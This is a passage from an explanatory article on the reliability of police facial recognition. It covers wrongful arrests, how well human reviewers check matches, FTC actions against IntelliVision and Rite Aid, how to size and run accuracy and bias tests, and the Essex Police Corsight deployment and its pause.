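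Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* quotes the sheriff's office as saying, "It is incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor." The office noted that both men had spent about half an hour with the seller. They were better witnesses than the manager in Dillon's case, but both chose from line-ups that police had built around the software's candidate, and the buyer's identification in court largely repeated his first one. With the invented figures above, two ordinary line-ups would multiply the odds by 36, while two line-ups held after a search would multiply them by 1.44.

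The office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". When reporters asked what percentage the office considers high enough to pursue a lead, it said it was working on an answer.

### How well people check the software

Police forces on both sides of the Atlantic say that people check the software's results. A reviewer's decision is further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. In the earlier Cognitec example, 99 matches were right and 267 were wrong, so 27 per cent were right. A reviewer who accepts 70 per cent of the right matches and 30 per cent of the wrong ones raises that share to 46 per cent. One who accepts 90 per cent of the right matches and 5 per cent of the wrong ones raises it to 87 per cent. Human review could therefore be an excellent safeguard, if reviewers are good enough at telling right matches from wrong ones.

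In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues measured the accuracy of people who check the software's candidates. Participants compared a photograph with a list of candidates that software had selected from a large collection of passport photographs. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces, partly because such a list contains only the closest lookalikes. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, so practice alone evidently doesn't help much. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Dillon's lawyers give an average error rate of about 30 per cent for professional examiners, which is consistent with this result.

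Telling reviewers the software's decision can also influence them. For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether volunteers believed that a computer or a person had made the decision. They changed how much resemblance people required before calling a pair a match, but didn't make people worse at telling faces apart. British police are probably wise to tell their operators to ignore the scores, although the experiment tested labels rather than percentages such as "93%".

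*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports that forensic examiners were far more accurate than students on difficult pairs of faces, and that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' judgements. But the examiners judged the pairs without seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas O'Connell, by Dillon's account, compared the mugshot with the video after he had been told of a 93 per cent match.

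### "An investigative lead only"

Under most American police rules on face recognition, a match is only a lead. The Jacksonville Beach order in force during the Dillon case called results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a Florida face database that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, calls its system "an investigative tool only" and said after Dillon sued that results "are never 'matches'".

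The rule is sound, but it doesn't specify what turns a lead into grounds for arrest. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably read the Jacksonville Beach order as allowing a line-up to count as the agency's own determination. Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a search followed by a photographic line-up. Their rule is better because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face.

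In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, a federal court in Kentucky considered an arrest based on even less evidence. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge found "good reason" to believe no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

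The ruling lets the lawsuit continue and denies the detective immunity at this stage. It doesn't decide whether he did what Osorio alleges, because a judge considering a request to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. The newsletter Uniting Now (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* that the search also returned a second man. If so, at least one of the two results had to be wrong, regardless of any other evidence.

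In January 2025, an Ohio judge threw out evidence from a murder suspect's home because police had relied on a face match to get the search warrant. The judge compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The comparison is good because a tip can be worth following up even when nobody knows how reliable its source is. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that prosecutors appealed, arguing that the match was one part of a larger investigation.

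None of this would necessarily have helped Richardson, because the Kentucky ruling concerns matches without corroboration, and two Florida judges accepted the line-ups in his case as corroboration.

### Why known wrongful arrests don't give an error rate

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face matches. That count alone isn't enough to judge whether the technology is reliable enough to use, because it doesn't include the total number of arrests that followed a search. If there were 15,000 such arrests, the known cases are 1 in 1,000, and if there were 1.5 million, they are 1 in 100,000.

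The count of 15 is also a minimum. Police in Maryland had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case didn't become public until April 2026. In June 2026 the State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville said it had identified two cases in which the technology had helped produce the wrong suspect, Dillon's and Richardson's. By September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) had reported on another innocent man caught up in an investigation by the same sheriff's office, whose case a judge had ordered expunged. Expunging a record is fair to the person arrested, but it makes the mistake harder for others to find.

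The people on the list tend to be those who could prove they were somewhere else. Timesheets cleared Richardson. An innocent man who had been at home alone would have had much more trouble clearing himself, and one who pleaded guilty to get out of jail might never be listed.

For the same reasons, the list can't measure differences between groups. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of those wrongly arrested are people of colour, and that Black people are the largest group. Software with higher false positive rates for Black people could produce this pattern, but so could police searching for Black suspects more often. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the number of searches for each group.

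## Testing a system on the population it will be used on

Buyers can't calculate a system's error rate from lists of wrongful arrests, so they need test results. The first results they see usually come from the vendor.

### Questions for a vendor

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security products. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies, and not on millions of faces as advertised, though training on millions wouldn't have proved the software accurate. The company settled,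 and the order forbids it to make claims about the software's accuracy or lack of bias without competent testing.

A year earlier the FTC had acted against a customer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid didn't test the system or ask about its accuracy before switching it on, although one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It then had no procedure for tracking how often alerts were wrong. Over five days, the system raised more than 900 alerts for one person on the watchlist, in over 130 shops across the country. Counting alerts would have exposed that fault. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

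A buyer can avoid both problems by asking for six things.

| Ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Software version | An update can change every score |
| Threshold | A vendor could quote TPIR at a low threshold and FPIR at a high one |
| Database size | Corsight's FPIR at a threshold of 55 is 1 in 570 with 180,000 images and an estimated 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 |
| Images | Results from portraits may not hold for a street camera |
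| People | An average can hide a group with far more errors |
| Error rate, with counts | "0.1 per cent" could be a share of comparisons, searches or alerts |

### Laboratory, scenario and operational tests

The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

A technology evaluation is a laboratory test that runs software on stored images or video. Testers can repeat it exactly with another product, so it is the best way to compare algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test used video from real police deployments, recorded in 2022 for a test of NEC's algorithm. The laboratory still classes the Corsight test as a technology evaluation because it ran the software on the recordings afterwards.

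A scenario evaluation tests the complete system, including cameras and lighting, on volunteers at a mock-up of the intended site. An operational evaluation tests it at the real site on the people who use it or walk past. Its conditions are the most realistic, but the tester seldom knows who those people are. Essex Police, for example, defines its recognition rate as a share of the times that listed people are "known to have passed" the cameras. In ordinary use nobody knows how often listed people pass, so a force can count false alerts but not misses.

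Between 2016 and 2019, London's police ran ten "operational" trials in which they looked for wanted people. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* describes a study that casts doubt on whether these were really trials. The objection is partly ethical, but there is also a practical problem, because searching for wanted people can't by itself measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR). Seeding the crowd with known volunteers, as in the Corsight test, solves this problem.

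### The procedure

1. Write down the intended use and the largest acceptable error before seeing any results. For a live camera, this might be an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in every group, at the watchlist size the force will use. A limit chosen afterwards tends to be one that the product has already met.
2. Recruit people like those the system will see, for both mated and non-mated searches. The same volunteers can serve for both, as they did in the Corsight test.
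3. Capture the images as in real use, with the same cameras, distances and light. The stored images matter just as much. If the real watchlist contains ten-year-old photographs and family snapshots, so should the test.
4. Freeze the software version, settings and threshold. A tester who uses the results to choose a threshold needs new people for the final test, because the chosen threshold will look better on the old ones than it really is.
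5. Report TPIR and FPIR for each group, with the counts and a confidence interval, which is a range of true rates that fit the results.
6. Estimate the base rate and calculate the PPV. If staff will see probabilities, calibrate the scores on local data.
7. Run a field trial with seeded volunteers at the real site.
8. Retest after any change of software, camera, threshold, image source or site. Recordings from the earlier test make this much cheaper.

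### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system has a true FPIR of *p*, and a tester makes *n* independent non-mated searches. The chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester needs to test about 3,000 people without a single error to show that the false positive identification rate is below 1 in 1,000. Doing this for six groups takes about 18,000 people, while the National Physical Laboratory had 401.

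Even 3,000 people per group is a bare minimum, because a good system may produce one false positive by chance. The table gives the number of people a test needs to show an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 while allowing a few errors. The last column shows the chance of passing for a system whose true FPIR is 1 in 5,000, five times better than required.

| Errors allowed | People needed per group | Chance that the good system passes |
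|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

TPIR can be measured with far fewer people. If the true figure is about 90 per cent, about 400 people are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points.

The Corsight test included 60 Black women, one of whom set off false alerts. The upper bound on the share of Black women prone to false alerts is therefore about one in 13. If none of the 60 had set off a false alert, the upper bound would still have been 3/60, or one in 20.

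These bounds apply to a database of 180,000 images, which was deliberately large so that the test would also support tighter bounds for smaller databases. If false positives rise in proportion to database size, a test with 180,000 images and no errors among 300 people implies an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 for 18,000 images. For 1,800 images, a test of 30 people with no errors would imply the same bound. But a bigger database adds comparisons without adding to the number of people tested. If one person in 100 is unusually easy to confuse with others, a sample of 30 has a 74 per cent chance of including nobody like that.

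### Ten walks by one person

The volunteers in the Corsight test made 3,988 walks past the cameras, ten each in most cases. At a threshold of 55, three people set off all seven false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's group averages show that one Black woman set off about five of them, and one Asian man and one Black man set off one each. The average rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83 per cent, so their individual rates add up to 50 per cent. Only one of them had any false alerts, so she had them on about half of her ten walks.

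If that woman had missed the test, the overall FPIR would have been 0.05 per cent instead of 0.17. Her walks weren't independent, because she had the same face each time and the database held the same images. For *n* people who each walk past *m* times, the number of independent walks that would give the same amount of information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between walks by the same person. If ρ is 0, every walk counts in full. If ρ is 1, ten walks are worth one.

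The laboratory correctly accounted for this by calculating a rate for each person and then measuring how much those rates varied. This gave a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of 0.13 percentage points. Treating the walks as independent would have given about 0.07. Doubling the standard error has the same effect as losing three-quarters of the sample, so the 3,988 walks gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and ρ was about 0.3.

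### "Not statistically significant" does not mean equal

At a threshold of 55, differences in FPIR between the six groups had a p-value of 0.47, meaning that if all six true rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large in 47 per cent of such tests. The laboratory counts a difference as statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so it classed the algorithm as equitable at 55. However, it noted that seven false alerts were too few to reveal any variation between groups.

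At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the differences became significant. The estimated false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women, scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, was 0.27 per cent, or about 1 in 370. Police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the algorithm failed. There is little reason to think that the difference disappears between 50 and 55. At 55, the estimate for Black women is 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit, but one more volunteer like the woman with five false alerts would have raised it to about 1 in 600.

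A rule that treats a system as fair unless a difference is significant favours small tests, which rarely find significant differences. It would be better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. For example, the TPIR at 55 was 90.8 per cent for Black volunteers and 87.6 per cent for White volunteers, a gap of 3.2 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 7. If the largest acceptable gap were five points, this test would not show whether the system passes or fails.

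Testers can also mistake chance variation for a real difference between groups. In 20 comparisons between equal groups, about one should be significant at the 5% level by chance. The laboratory did not correct for this.

### What Essex Police knew when it bought the system

Essex Police chose its live cameras between January and July 2024. Jennings (2026), the senior officer who authorises its deployments, sets out the force's evidence in *Equality impact assessment*. Corsight, which supplies the algorithm, had provided results from two American tests in 2022.

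In the figures attributed to NIST, the rate at which two strangers matched was 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for White women. Corsight called the difference of 0.0006 the smallest of any algorithm tested. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* found nothing on NIST's website to support this. The data there showed about 100 times as many false positives for West African women as for Eastern European men, and at least 21 algorithms had a smaller ratio between their best and worst groups.

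NIST also confirmed to the magazine that the figures were for one-to-one comparisons. If a system made 2,000 separate comparisons for each passer-by at a false match rate of 0.0011, nearly nine in ten passers-by would set off a false alert. The force's real setting must be much stricter, so these figures don't describe how its cameras perform.

The US Department of Homeland Security ran the other test and reported that the algorithm identified 99.8 per cent of people overall. But it checked for bias only in how often the system found the right person, and didn't compare false positives. In an earlier version of its assessment, the force also promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", saying that setting was fair to all groups. The figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's algorithm, which Essex doesn't use.

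The force tested the system over two days in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The tests produced no false positives at a threshold of 45, and the force then chose 55 to be safer. According to Computer Weekly, it had done no "formal or detailed" testing as of January 2025. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, accuses the force of taking Corsight's claims at face value and deploying a system it hadn't tested. The charge that it did no testing overlooks the July tests, but the charge that it took Corsight's claims at face value seems fair. Jennings points out that there was no agreed national standard, so each force had to ask its supplier for results. That explains why the force relied on Corsight, but it was also a good reason to run a proper test before deployment.

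Evidence of this kind can also spread between forces. Kent Police (2026) lists the same two supplier results in its own assessment, along with the later trial in Essex.

### The Cambridge trial and the pause

The first false alert came in Southend on 19 October 2024, when the cameras scanned 39,401 faces and raised five alerts, four of them correct. The force traced the mistake to a thumbnail image on the watchlist. It then reran the day's footage at a threshold of 40 and got four more matches. These appeared to be people on the watchlist, but staff couldn't be certain.

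If all four were on the list, the cameras found four of at least eight listed people, or no more than half. Eight people are far too few to estimate the TPIR reliably, but any force that keeps its footage for a few weeks could repeat this check after every deployment and add up the results.

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers ran a trial for Essex Police in which 188 actors walked past cameras in active use on police vans in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. It recognised men more often than women, and it identified about ten more Black people than White people for every 100 of each group who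 passed.

Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025, and the force stopped its deployments on 26 August. Jennings gives both the false alerts and the Cambridge results as reasons, but the force has publicly emphasised the possible bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the pause became widely known only in March 2026, through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office.

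The August alerts show why a test needs realistic watchlist images. One came from a tiny file that the system should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, just above the threshold. But the third scored 75.46, and its watchlist image was a large file showing a missing child from the side. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, which used 180,000 custody images, no false alert scored above 61. The volunteers' reference images were front-facing portraits too. A buyer who relied on that test might have thought a false alert at 75 was practically impossible.

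Essex Police tells the public that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts, but Jennings says one of the images was of reasonable quality and another was well above the recommended file size.

### Why one test found half and the other 89 per cent

The Cambridge result differs from the National Physical Laboratory's 89 per cent at the same threshold by 39 percentage points, which is too much to be due to chance. With 188 people, the Cambridge figure should be within about seven percentage points of the true one.

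Several differences between the tests could have contributed. The National Physical Laboratory used reference portraits taken on the same day as the video, so nobody had aged or changed their hair. It filmed on five bright, sunny days and told volunteers to stay within view of the cameras. The Cambridge trial took place in February and was designed to imitate real conditions, including covered faces. Even across the laboratory's five sunny days, the TPIR ranged from 84 to 93 per cent.

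The cameras are another likely cause. The laboratory used video from other forces' systems, while the Cambridge researchers tested the cameras and settings that Essex used. A lens that covers too wide an area, for example, would make faces small in the image and lower their scores. The software versions may also have differed, since Corsight changed its algorithm in response to the Cambridge results.

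The false alert record also suggests that faces score lower in Essex than in the laboratory's test. For a watchlist of 1,800, the test results imply one false alert per 57,000 faces, or about 45 in the 2,586,230 faces that Essex Police scanned before the pause. The force recorded four. This is probably partly because most people in Essex are White, and White volunteers had no false alerts in the test. Weighting the test results by each ethnic group's census share in England and Wales lowers the prediction to about nine, though that estimate depends on the same three volunteers. Lower scores could explain the remaining difference, because they reduce both false and correct alerts.

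The Cambridge trial is better evidence of how many wanted people walk past the Essex cameras unnoticed, because it tested the whole system in the county. The laboratory's test is better for comparing algorithms and for estimating false positives, which can't be estimated well without a large database.

The studies disagree less about bias than the force suggests. Both found that the system recognised Black men most often. At 55 the laboratory measured a TPIR of 94.3 per cent for Black men and 86.5 for White men, a gap almost as large as the one in Cambridge. It didn't find significant differences across the six groups, but that is weak evidence against a gap that another study had already found. (Some of the laboratory's gap may be due to location, since more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest TPIR.)

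Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) claims that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false positives. That is wrong for the laboratory's test at thresholds of 50 and below, and doubtful for the Cambridge trial, in which four of six false positives involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. If the six were independent, chance would produce at least four involving Black people about 3 per cent of the time. But if one person caused several of them, as in the laboratory's test, the result is much weaker evidence. The researchers' description, "suggestive rather than conclusive", quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, seems right.

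### The decision to resume

In November 2025 the force took the conflicting results to the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025). The committee advised it not to ignore either study, and to bring both research teams together to find out why their results differed. It also recommended regular tests suited to the people of Essex.

The Cambridge researchers had suggested a lower threshold. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 or above 55. Taylor accepted that 51 was possible, but thought that identifying 1.7 percentage points more people was not necessarily worth 0.23 points more false alarms. The 0.23 figure appears to be for a database of 180,000 images. With the force's usual watchlist of about 2,000, the increase would be about one extra false alarm in 39,000 faces. The 1.7 points also come from a test in which the system already found nine people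 in ten, so the gain could be quite different on cameras where it misses half. The advice would have been more useful if it had used the force's own watchlist size and the Cambridge results.

The force kept its threshold at 55 and resumed in April 2026. It had raised the minimum face size in live video from 50 to 60 pixels, and the system now rejects watchlist images with faces under 100 pixels wide. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives Corsight's figures for the next 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alerts is probably below 1 in 118,000 faces. Officers approached people after only 143 of the alerts, so it is harder to confirm that the other 30 were correct.

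The number of people missed is much less certain. The 173 correct alerts imply about 21 misses if the cameras find 89 per cent of listed people, but about 168 if they find 50.7 per cent. Corsight reports that it has reduced the gap between groups and is working on further improvements, so neither study necessarily describes the software now in use. Only another trial with volunteers can show whether the changes worked.

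The force plans to review its alerts every three months by age, sex and ethnicity. These reviews are worth doing, but they can't detect the problem the Cambridge researchers found, because people the system misses don't set off alerts.

Essex Police also confuses the results for different databases in its public explanation. It puts the chance of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The 0.2 per cent figure comes from the test with 180,000 images, and the one in 57,000 figure comes from the estimate for 1,800 images.

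### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone has to establish who is in each test image, which can take weeks. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this work for one-to-one comparisons.

The tester supplies a list of names, and a program finds recent photographs of each person on the web. Many of these photographs show somebody else, such as a teammate or a spouse. Several face recognition services then score every pair of faces found under the same name. Photographs of the named person should all match one another, while most photographs of other people match nothing.

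Suppose a search returns three photographs of an athlete and one of her coach, and a service scores every pair as 1 or 0:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 1, 1, 0) gives (3, 3, 3, 0), which is the same list times 3. The list is therefore called an eigenvector of the table, and 3 is its eigenvalue. The 1s in the list mark the athlete's photographs, and the eigenvalue is the number of those photographs. Real scores are less tidy, but the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue still marks the largest group of matching faces. The method settles disagreements between the services by majority vote and drops any name with two large groups. It then uses the resulting labels to calculate each service's error rates.

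Knott and colleagues tested this method on five commercial services, including Amazon's Rekognition, using photographs of 80 celebrities and a separate list of 2,755 Olympic athletes. To check the method, one of the researchers labelled the faces by hand, which took 200 hours. The estimated error curves closely matched those from the hand labels. The services were less accurate for Asian women.

This method is an inexpensive way to compare cloud services, which NIST doesn't test. Its main weakness is that the systems being tested help produce the labels used to score them. If most of them fail to recognise an athlete in goggles, the method labels that photograph as somebody else, and their misses are not counted. Suppose this happens to 1 per cent of the genuine photographs. That hardly matters for a service that misses 10 per cent, but it could hide most of the errors of one that misses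 1.5 per cent.

The method also needs the names of people with many public photographs, so it tests software on press pictures of celebrities and athletes. It can't measure how well a street camera recognises shoppers in Southend, which still requires a field trial.

### Cost and privacy

Recruiting thousands of people in every group would be too expensive for most police forces or shops, but they could share the cost. The Corsight test needed no new volunteers, because the 401 people filmed in 2022 had agreed to further police evaluations. A larger national collection of footage could serve every force, as long as its owners kept it away from vendors who might train on it. Each force would then need only a few hundred local volunteers to check the TPIR of its own cameras.

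False positives are even easier to count in live use, since nearly every passer-by is a non-mated search. But the force won't know the ethnicity or age of the people who didn't set off alerts, so it can't calculate an FPIR for each group without counting how many people from that group walk past.

A representative test raises a privacy objection because it collects people's faces, ages and ethnicities, sometimes including children's. Volunteers can consent to this, but the people in the laboratory's 180,000 custody images and the crowds in its video did not volunteer. The laboratory held no identifying data on the crowds and discarded the alerts they triggered.

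Artificial faces would avoid much of the intrusion. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) uses them to vary one condition at a time, such as a mask, sunglasses or blur, which is difficult with real photographs. But thresholds that Apila set on artificial faces gave very different error rates on real ones, so the final test still needs real people.

Privacy concerns justify limiting what testers keep and for how long, but not skipping the test, because a system in use collects far more faces, from people who never agreed to it. Essex scanned more than two and a half million faces before its pause, while the Cambridge trial used 188 paid actors.

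Some groups are too small for a tester to recruit 3,000 members. The tester can still report the upper bound on the error rate for such a group, and the buyer can set the threshold as if the true rate were that high.
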